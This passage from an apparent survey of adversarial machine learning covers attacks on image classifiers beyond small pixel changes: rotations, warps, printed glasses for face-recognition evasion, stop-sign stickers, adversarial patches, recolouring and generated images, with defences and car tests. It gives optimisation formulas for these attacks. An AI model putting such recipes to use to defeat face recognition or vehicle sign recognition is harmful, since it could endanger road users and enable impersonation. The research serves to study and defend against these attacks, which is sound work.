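Adversarial training inside an L-infinity ball gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the network far more vulnerable. Shifts seem to account for most of the drop in accuracy on MNIST. Under shifts alone, the adversarially trained network was 34.1% accurate and the ordinary one 89.8%, while under rotations alone the two were nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy by about 3 points under grid search but lowered it by 12 on unmodified images.

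Engstrom and colleagues' tests on rotated images show that training against small pixel changes can weaken a model against a change anyone could make by hand. These tests are stronger evidence against relying on the norm ball than the random lines Gilmer and colleagues drew on MNIST digits, because they include comparable figures for undefended networks. When the team added PGD perturbations to rotated images, the two attacks together reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. They concluded that robustness to one is largely "orthogonal" to robustness to the other.

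### Why gradient search fails

Mądry and colleagues had found that gradient searches inside a norm ball ended at very similar losses from many random starting points. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against an image's rotation angle and horizontal shift, they found many separate peaks, a lot of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the model still gives the right label. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction. An ImageNet network could also mislabel a picture at two angles but label it correctly at an angle between them.

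Having only three parameters seems to make it harder for a search to recover when it gets stuck, since it has few other directions to try. But it also makes an exhaustive search practical. Testing the whole grid takes 775 queries, whereas trying just two values for every number in a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² queries.

Researchers who tested a defence only with gradient-based attacks could have badly overestimated its robustness. Engstrom and colleagues trained one ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 66.1% under gradient search, slightly higher than on unmodified pictures, but only 32.9% under grid search. In every network for which they compared the attacks, ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. This is an example of what Gilmer and colleagues called hardness inversion, because an attacker who knows the model can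 also make random tries and so should not do worse than one who doesn't.

For the same reason, Engstrom and colleagues questioned how close the gradient method of Kanbak and colleagues came to the true smallest transformation. The comparison with the grid suggests that it came fairly close on MNIST, but Kanbak and colleagues made no such comparison on ImageNet because the grid was too slow there.

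### Training on the worst of ten

The usual remedy for sensitivity to rotation is data augmentation, or training on randomly transformed copies of the images. It nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by less than 2 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 10 points.

Engstrom and colleagues then adapted adversarial training. A full grid search would have taken too long and gradient search was unreliable, so they used the worst-of-10 attack. For each training picture, they tried ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy stayed at 76%.

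They also tried a defence that works after training. The classifier labels several copies of the input image, each randomly shifted by up to 5% and rotated by up to 15°, and returns the most common label. This should help because transformations close to a harmful one are often harmless. The next table gives accuracy under grid search.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
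| Random rotations and shifts in training | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training over a wider range, with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |

Voting was much less useful by itself. Under grid search, it raised the undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 40.2% but lowered the undefended MNIST network's to 18.8%. Even with the best ImageNet defence, accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower on attacked images than on unmodified ones.

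Kanbak and colleagues had also trained a network on the transformations that fooled it. After one extra pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, the average size of the smallest transformation that fooled it rose from 1.13 to 1.78 on their scale. Training on random transformations raised it to 1.55. Both groups found that harmful transformations make better training data than random ones.

### Moving every pixel separately

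*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves each pixel separately, whereas a rotation moves them all by one rule. The attack computes a flow field, which gives each pixel of the new picture a small arrow (Δu, Δv) pointing to the place in the original from which it takes its brightness. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the attacker chooses 1,568 numbers.

The place (u, v) that an arrow points to usually lies between pixels, and bilinear interpolation supplies its brightness:

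new brightness = Σ x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

The sum covers the four pixels q around that place, each with brightness x_q and position (u_q, v_q), and gives nearer pixels more weight. If an arrow points 0.3 pixels to the right, from a white pixel (1) towards a black one (0), the new brightness is 0.7. The same arrow changes nothing in an area of even colour. This may help explain why the largest movements in Xiao and colleagues' examples tended to be along the edges of objects.

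The formula has a gradient, so a standard optimisation routine can search for the flow field that minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first term compares the network's score for the label the attacker wants with its highest score for any other label, and stops falling once the wanted label wins. The second takes the place of the norm. For every pair of neighbouring pixels p and q, it adds

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

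which is large when neighbours move differently. The constant τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main experiments, sets the balance between the terms. The penalty limits how unevenly the picture moves, but not how far. If every arrow is the same, the whole picture shifts and the penalty is zero.

Xiao and colleagues' warping attack succeeded against undefended networks at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and 98.8% on CIFAR-10. They also tested it against three kinds of adversarial training, all based on L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the warped digits succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while two attacks that changed pixel values within the budget succeeded at most 9% of the time. On CIFAR-10, warped images succeeded 30% to 49% of the time and the pixel attacks 5% to 23%.

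These figures show that the defences do not cover warping, but not that warping is the stronger attack. The pixel attacks had a fixed budget while the warps had only a penalty, and there is no common unit for comparing their sizes. The pixel attacks were also fairly weak, since Mądry and colleagues' own PGD attack caused errors on more than half of CIFAR-10 test images at the same budget.

To check whether the warps were visible, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph and its warped copy side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped copy in 47.0% of 2,740 answers, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The study used 600 ImageNet-sized photographs altered to fool an undefended network. No comparable study covers the warps that beat defended networks, which were applied to digits and thumbnails and may have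 been larger.

### Another ball?

Engstrom and colleagues' limits on angle and shift are a kind of ball, measured in degrees and pixels of movement instead of brightness. Xiao and colleagues set no fixed limit, but Zhang and Wang soon added one in *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019). They argued that a smoothness penalty doesn't measure an attack's strength, so nobody can use it to compare defences. Their version replaces the penalty with a cap on how far each pixel can move, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Both limits keep the standard threat model and change only how distance is measured.

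A limit on shifts separates harmless changes from label-changing ones better than an L2 ball does. Unlike any L2 ball, a three-pixel limit allows the shifted white bar but excludes the erased stroke that turns an 8 into a 9, because shifting a picture cannot delete a line from the middle of it. Within such limits, a defender can give the altered picture its original label with little risk of error, which makes worst-of-10 training possible.

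A defence against rotations and shifts can be narrow. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated pictures with black corners, and it kept 59.9% accuracy under grid search. Accuracy fell to 40.6% when they filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture instead, using the same angles and shifts. Training on both kinds of filling largely closed the gap, but a defender would first have to think of the second kind, and would face the same problem with any other change left off the list of permitted changes.

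Small warps are also closer to pixel perturbations than rotations are. Zhang and Wang found that 20 gradient steps reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.1% accuracy with displacements of at most 0.3 pixels, so gradient search works well on flow fields. A network with ordinary PGD adversarial training kept 45.6% accuracy without training on warped images. Training on warps raised accuracy against PGD from zero to 18.7%. Zhang and Wang therefore disputed the claim that robustness to spatial changes and robustness to pixel changes are orthogonal. Their result is plausible for such small displacements, which mostly alter brightness along edges, but it does not contradict the finding about 30° rotations.

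In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found on three datasets that as they strengthened L-infinity adversarial training, networks became better at resisting warps but tended to become worse at resisting rotations and shifts. They also combined warps with rotations and shifts in a single gradient search, and its loss plots looked much smoother than those for rotations and shifts alone. Whether gradient search fails may therefore depend on how the attacker describes the movement, although a smooth plot is weaker evidence than a comparison with a full grid search.

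A network can be trained against several kinds of change at once, but its robustness is hard to measure. Zhang and Wang trained one network on pictures with both warps and pixel perturbations. It was 92.1% accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, 68.0% under warps, 64.0% under PGD and 53.1% under both together. Accuracy under PGD fell to 52.7% when they ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 20, so the other two accuracies under attack may also be too high.

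### Shifts and rotations in newer models

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether training on far more pictures had removed the problem in later models. They used shifts that imitate a slight turn of the camera. They resized each ImageNet photograph to 256 pixels square, cropped it to 224 pixels square, and moved the crop by one pixel, so that one line of pixels left the picture and another entered on the opposite side. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed in view.

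At least one such shift changed the label of 6.5% of the photographs with DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose image model, and 14.6% with open-CLIP, which had trained on two billion captioned pictures. Allowing shifts of up to nine pixels raised the figures to 15.8% and 34.8%. Shifman and Weiss also report that one-pixel shifts significantly change the models' internal description of about 40% of images. They counted a change when the model picked a different nearest match from 1,300 pictures of the same class, which can happen while the label stays the same.

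Their remedy requires no new training. A fixed formula scores every possible smaller square within the picture, and the classifier sees only the highest-scoring one. A shifted picture still contains most of the same squares, so the formula usually picks the same one. If the best square is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that an attacker can change the answer with a shift of up to Δ pixels is at most

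1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

for a picture n pixels wide and a square k pixels wide. With n = 224 and k = 140, this is 9% for one-pixel shifts, but 58% for nine-pixel shifts. In practice the method did better. With DINOv2, one-pixel shifts changed only 1.3% of labels, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Other researchers have redesigned the network itself. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares original and redesigned versions of a small vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches. It tests them under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. Under the worst shift for each picture, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the original network, but only from 70.5% to 69.9% for the redesigned one. An earlier design lost no accuracy under whole-pixel shifts, but fell from 68.4% to 62.9% when half-pixel shifts were allowed.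 Cyclic shifts are easier to handle than real camera movement. Shifman and Weiss tested a network built to withstand cyclic shifts and found that a realistic one-pixel shift still changed 2.7% of the labels it assigned.

Large rotations remain much harder to handle than shifts. In one test, *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to outline objects. The overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 on upright pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A quarter turn is three times the limit in the 2017 attack, and photographs rarely have that orientation unless someone has rotated them.

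Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 560 pictures. At least one of eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini's for 17%. Rotating the picture by 30° in one direction or the other changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% and Gemini's for 16%. Some of the changes under rotation may be correct, since many of the benchmark's questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues never combined a shift with a rotation, so an attacker who searched a full grid of combinations would probably find more failures.

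Shifting a picture can correct a model's answer as well as make it wrong. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that was right 61.7% of the time on unmodified pictures. For about 17% of pictures, at least one shift changed the answer. Across all the shifts, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, so average accuracy hardly changed. An attacker who can choose the shift needs only one that makes a right answer wrong. They also found that larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more stable.

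## Printed patches and altered objects

An attacker who alters a real object cannot choose how a camera will see it. Rotations and shifts, which help an attacker who uploads an image file, become obstacles, and printing adds further errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues could fool a face recognition network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. Printing and scanning such a change introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, enough to mask it. An attack that has to pass through a printer and a camera therefore usually has to be visible.

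### Glasses and road signs

Sharif and colleagues printed their attack on the front of a pair of glasses and left the rest of the face alone. They used gradient descent to find a change r to the colours of the frames that would make a network recognise the wearer as a chosen person:

minimise Σ L(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum covers a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the frames work for more than one pose. TV (total variation) is large when there are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture accurately. NPS (non-printability score) is large when the printer cannot produce the colours. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two penalties. To avoid recognition altogether, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the wearer's own name.

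Each pair of frames cost about $0.22 to print on an inkjet printer. Three of the researchers wore them indoors and tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. With frames that covered 6% of the image, or 10% for one wearer on one network, they avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. Attempts to impersonate a randomly assigned person succeeded in 16% to 100% of photographs, depending on the wearer and the target. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, but in only 48% when the network also had to reach a confidence threshold.

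A road sign is a harder target because a car's camera captures it from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimised their changes over photographs of real signs in varied conditions and over digitally altered copies. They first attacked the sign's whole surface, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then confined the attack to those areas, producing black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

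They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. Their classifier labelled every photograph "Speed Limit 45". When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the classifier gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers designed for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

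The researchers made white-box attacks on classifiers they had built themselves, and cropped every image to the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the stickers on object detectors, which do both, and found that the detectors still recognised the signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and reported that an improved version of the attack had since fooled YOLO, a widely used detector.

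An attacker can also put a dotted sticker on the camera instead of on the sign, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes.

### Optimising over random transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a general way to make an attack survive changes of viewpoint, called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker first describes the changes that might occur between the object and the classifier as a random transformation t. For a printed picture, t might rotate, resize, darken and add noise. For a solid object, t takes the colour pattern on its surface and renders the object from a random viewpoint. The attacker then looks for the pattern x′ that solves

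maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

where E is the average over random transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalises visible differences from the original pattern x, measured in LAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences people see. At each step, the attacker samples new transformations, averages the gradient over them and adjusts the pattern.

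Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label, and the altered versions received that label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also altered ten simulated objects, with 20 target labels for each, and succeeded from 83.4% of viewpoints. They then had an altered turtle and an altered baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from varied viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, but it labelled the altered turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in 2, and the altered baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10.

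The method still starts from a particular object and is meant to preserve its appearance. But Athalye and colleagues found that the attack generally needs a larger change to work under a wider range of transformations, so an attacker who wants to succeed from many viewpoints has a reason to accept a more noticeable change.

### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped both the starting object and the penalty for visible change. Their attacker designs a sticker p that makes a classifier report a chosen label wherever someone puts it:

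p̂ = argmax E[ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The function A applies a transformation t to the patch, such as rotating or resizing it, and pastes the result onto image x at location l. The average is over random images, locations and transformations, so that the patch's effect does not depend on any particular background. Training repeats these steps on many images and adjusts only the patch.

In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed patch on the table, the network labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because they had trained the patch on VGG16 and four other ImageNet networks. For a black-box version, they trained a patch on four of the five networks and tested it on the fifth.

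Brown and colleagues tested each patch at several sizes, using 400 random images and positions per size. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) report in *LaVAN* that, in the white-box case, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. When Brown and colleagues disguised the patch as a tie-dye peace sign, it needed about 35% for a similar result. Reliable black-box success also took a much larger area than attacks tailored to one image, though the patches were still far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. A printed patch sometimes worked on Demitasse, a phone app whose model they could not access, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

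The patch changes the threat model in several ways. The attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene, so there is no starting image to stay close to. People can see the patch, but many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a passer-by may take it for art. In a workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues suggested that an obvious sticker might still fool an airport system that looks for weapons and laptops. One expert can also publish a patch for anyone to print, so the person who uses it needs no knowledge of machine learning. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later collected ready-made patches that work across different images and models, but for defenders to use in testing.

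Karmon and colleagues studied how small a visible patch could be, but did not try to print theirs. They used a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and placed it near a corner to avoid the main object. When they optimised the square for one image and one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. Training it over random images and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had, removed this weakness. In the corner of 100 new images, these squares produced the chosen label 74.1% of the time and some wrong label 78.9% of the time. If the pixel values could exceed the range that an image can store, the figures rose to 89% and 100%. Each square worked only on the network it was made for, and success varied widely with the target label, from "baseball", which usually succeeded, to "volcano", which seldom did.

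### Is a patch still a norm-bounded attack?

Mathematically, an attack with a fixed-size patch is a special case of an L0-bounded attack, with a restriction on location. A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 image replaces about 1,000 pixels, so the result is within an L0 distance of about 1,000 from the original. The patch attacker is also weaker than a white-box L0 attacker, who can change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image and choose the changes after seeing it.

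The objection is correct about any one patched image, but it leaves out what limits the attacker. The L0 ball was supposed to contain images that look like the original, and a patch is not meant to preserve that resemblance. A real scene doesn't fix the budget either, since an attacker whose sticker fails can print a bigger one. An L0 ball this large can also contain images whose correct label differs from the original's, as the study of hand-edited digits showed. Confining the changes to one small region away from the main object makes the original label much more likely to remain correct.

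Another objection is that a photograph of a banana beside a bright sticker may have no single correct label. Brown and colleagues' explanation of why the patch works partly supports this objection. ImageNet pictures often contain several things but have only one label, so a classifier learns to report the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Their patches also sometimes resembled the target. If a person would call the sticker a picture of a toaster, "toaster" is not clearly a mistake. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector that labels each object separately would report a toaster where the patch was, without changing its label for the banana.

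The comparison with a real toaster weakens this objection, because if the classifier were only labeling the most noticeable object, a picture of a toaster should have worked about as well as the patch. The objection also has little force against the other attacks, since a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign and identifying a man in printed glasses as Milla Jovovich is still an error.

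Karmon and colleagues disputed the explanation. They used gradients to compute which pixels would have to change most to undo the effect of their square patches. The most active region of the image overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases when measured by largest change, and in at most 5.4% when measured by total change. A region chosen at random would overlap it about 2.7% of the time, so the gradients mostly failed to point to the patch. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a patch could determine the label and still have a small gradient if it would take a large change to weaken its effect.

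### Certified defences

The restriction to one region gives a defender an advantage that the norm ball does not, because covering that region removes the whole attack. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, built a defence on this idea that works with any image classifier. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the procedure tries many positions:

1. It covers one area of the image at a time with a blank mask and has the classifier label each masked copy. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
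2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The masks have to be large enough and close enough together for one of them to hide the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the masks are s pixels apart and m pixels wide, where

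s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, there are 36 masks, set 33 pixels apart. Each is 64 pixels wide and covers four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks saves computing time, but each must cover more of the picture.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label. At least one first-round mask hides the patch, and the copy with that mask gets the right label, so the copies can never all agree on a wrong one. A copy with a wrong label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. A copy whose first mask hides the patch keeps the right label under every second mask and passes.

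On ImageNet, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on clean images, and 62.1% of images passed the check for a square patch covering 2% of the image. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, the 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy against every such patch, whatever it contains and even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The guarantee's main weakness is the patch size it assumes. The toaster patch needed about 10% of the image, five times the area the guarantee covers. Xiang and colleagues also analysed other shapes and multiple patches, but the defender has to plan for these in advance. The check requires the correct label, so it can measure reliability over a test set but cannot certify the prediction for a new, unlabelled photograph. *MRCert* (2026) tries to provide certificates after deployment, for images that may already contain a patch.

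The guarantee can also hold for very few images when the kind of image changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two classifiers of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It certified only 1.7% of test images for one and 4.8% for the other. Against actual patches, all of them digital, accuracy was slightly lower with the defence than without it, because the classifiers had not learned to read partly covered signs. Training them on masked signs raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.4 points.

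### Tests on production cars

Most of the attacks on signs and faces used models that the researchers had trained or could inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, using altered speed limit signs. But success on one system is weak evidence about others, and the next broad test had much less alarming results.

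In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four 2023 and 2024 car models from major brands. The attacks, which included the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, make a sign undetectable and had already worked on models they weren't designed for. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they rebuilt each attack using two public detectors. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

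In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks between research models. One of the two successes came from the sticker attack, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the earlier work. Results on research models were therefore a poor guide to both failure and success on the cars.

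Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car that remembers signs needs to detect a sign only once, so an attack meant to hide it must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance of at least one success.

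When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the car without it also resisted all six versions of the stop sign attack.

The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park and measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked. They also show only that attacks designed on other models seldom transfer. An attacker who obtained a car's own software might do better, but that takes far more effort than knocking the sign over. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested only one model from each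 of four.

Work from 2026 has mostly added new attacks rather than new evidence about products. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested the sticker attack on a real speed limit sign, using two printed bars that covered about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary research classifiers, each tested at four distances, identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while versions trained with a new defence did so in 12. The bars were not designed to fool the defended versions, and the camera was at most 4.6 metres from the sign.

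Claims about commercial systems have been harder to assess. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reported that in August a security researcher covered a Toyota in a computer-generated pattern meant to confuse Flock's roadside cameras. According to *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę"* (2026), from the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl, the claim that the pattern worked comes from the project's creator. In September, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) described black-and-white stripes that make software misjudge the distance to an obstacle, which could cause a vehicle to swerve or crash.

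Attackers may be able to change a camera's image substantially without using a visible patch. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which cameras can record but people cannot see. They report high success rates across 12 research models, at distances of up to 20 metres. The attacker can switch the pattern on and change it remotely.

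## Colour changes and generated images

A patch replaces only a small part of a picture, while recolouring can change nearly every pixel without moving the outlines of objects. Some attackers use a neural network to generate an entirely new picture. The further the picture is from any labelled original, the more freedom the attacker has, but the harder it is to be sure of the correct label.

### Negatives and shifted colours

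Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, tested classifiers on photographic negatives, which replace each pixel value v with 1 − v. A network that was 99.2% accurate on MNIST digits was only 34.7% accurate on their negatives. On German road signs, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. Ten people who matched the signs to a chart of examples were 98.5% accurate on the original images and 97.3% accurate on the negatives, although nobody had told them to expect negatives.

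The networks did better on CIFAR-10, where the most accurate one still had an accuracy of 47.9%. Hosseini and colleagues thought this was because CIFAR-10 classes already contain objects of many colours, such as different kinds of birds. They coined the term "semantic adversarial examples" for transformed images that the model mislabels even though they still show the same thing.

Each picture has only one negative, so an attacker who uses negatives has no alternatives to search through. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) let the attacker adjust hue and saturation instead. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). The attack shifts every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. For example, shifting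 the hue by a third of the wheel turns a pixel with red, green and blue levels of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 into one with levels of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Its value is still 0.8, but two of its levels have changed by 0.6, about 19 times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

The search makes up to 1,000 random tries and stops when the model makes an error. Each try draws a hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero and its permitted range widens with each try, so the search tends to find natural-looking pictures first. The attacker needs only the model's predicted labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

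| Network | Unmodified images | Under the colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, L-infinity adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on randomly recoloured images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The attack's first try alone, which changes only the hue, fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against recolouring. Training on recoloured images worked much better, though Hosseini and Poovendran expected a network trained this way to remain vulnerable to other changes of this kind.

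The gap between robustness to norm-bounded attacks and robustness to colour changes persists. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested a recent defence designed for several Lp norms on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The defence kept 25.5% accuracy under a strong L-infinity attack but only 2.9% under a newer colour attack.

Hosseini and Poovendran supported their claim that the recoloured images kept their labels with example pictures and the psychological finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Relying on shape is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where a blue horse is still a horse, but less safe for ImageNet, which has separate classes for oranges and lemons. Hosseini and colleagues had already warned that even a negative image might change the correct label in a dataset with many closely related classes.

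### Searching near an existing image

A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. After successful training, most random vectors produce a plausible picture, and a small change to the vector usually makes a small change to the picture, such as a thicker pen stroke. An attacker can therefore search through vectors instead of pixels, and most of the candidates will look like real pictures.

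Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used this to alter existing images. Besides a generator G, they trained an inverter I, which estimates the vector that would produce a given image x. For a classifier f, the attacker then looks for the vector z that solves

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search draws 5,000 random vectors close to I(x). If none of them changes the label, it widens the range slightly and tries again. Otherwise, it keeps the label-changing vector closest to I(x). A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it. Neither version needs gradients, so the attack also works on classifiers that have none. On MNIST, with 64-dimensional vectors, the average distance to an error was 1.24 for a classifier with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for one with 98.7%. In one case, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made the more accurate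 classifier label it a 3.

The same method also works on sentences. Zhao and colleagues tested models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Given a first sentence about a man grilling, one model correctly classified "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. When the attack changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", the model classified it as following from the first.

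This attack keeps the result close to an original, but it measures closeness between latent vectors. A small distance between these vectors does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguished churches from towers with 71.3% accuracy. The changes that produced the label "tower" included narrowing the buildings, sharpening a roof and turning a tree into a tower. If a picture has gained a tower, the new label may well be correct, and Hosseini and Poovendran excluded such images from their definition for this reason.

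Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they had only assumed small changes would preserve the class, and that they had seen exceptions. They ran a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. People said 88% of the digits that fooled the weaker classifier looked handwritten, and 71% of those that fooled the better one. The researchers asked people how natural the digits looked and which was closer to the original, but didn't ask them to name the digit. If the attack had turned a 5 into a neat 3, the result would still have looked handwritten.

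### Building images from scratch

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image and gave a formal definition of what remains. Let O be the set of images that people can label, o(x) the label people give to image x, and f(x) the model's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of the set

A_u = {x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

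For comparison, they defined the norm-bounded kind using a set T of test images:

A_p = {x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

Every member of A_p also belongs to A_u, because the last condition in A_p requires the model and people to disagree. A_u also contains rotated and recoloured images that the model misclassifies, as long as people can still label them. It includes unmodified photographs that the model gets wrong, so a test set attack also produces unrestricted adversarial examples.

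To find new members of A_u, Song and colleagues trained a class-conditional generator g(z, y), which takes a label y as well as a random vector z. An auxiliary classifier c, trained alongside it, learns to recognise the intended class. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of class s that the model f labels t. The attack looks for the vector z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the terms are:

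- **L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s)):** falls as the attacked model becomes more confident in the wrong label.
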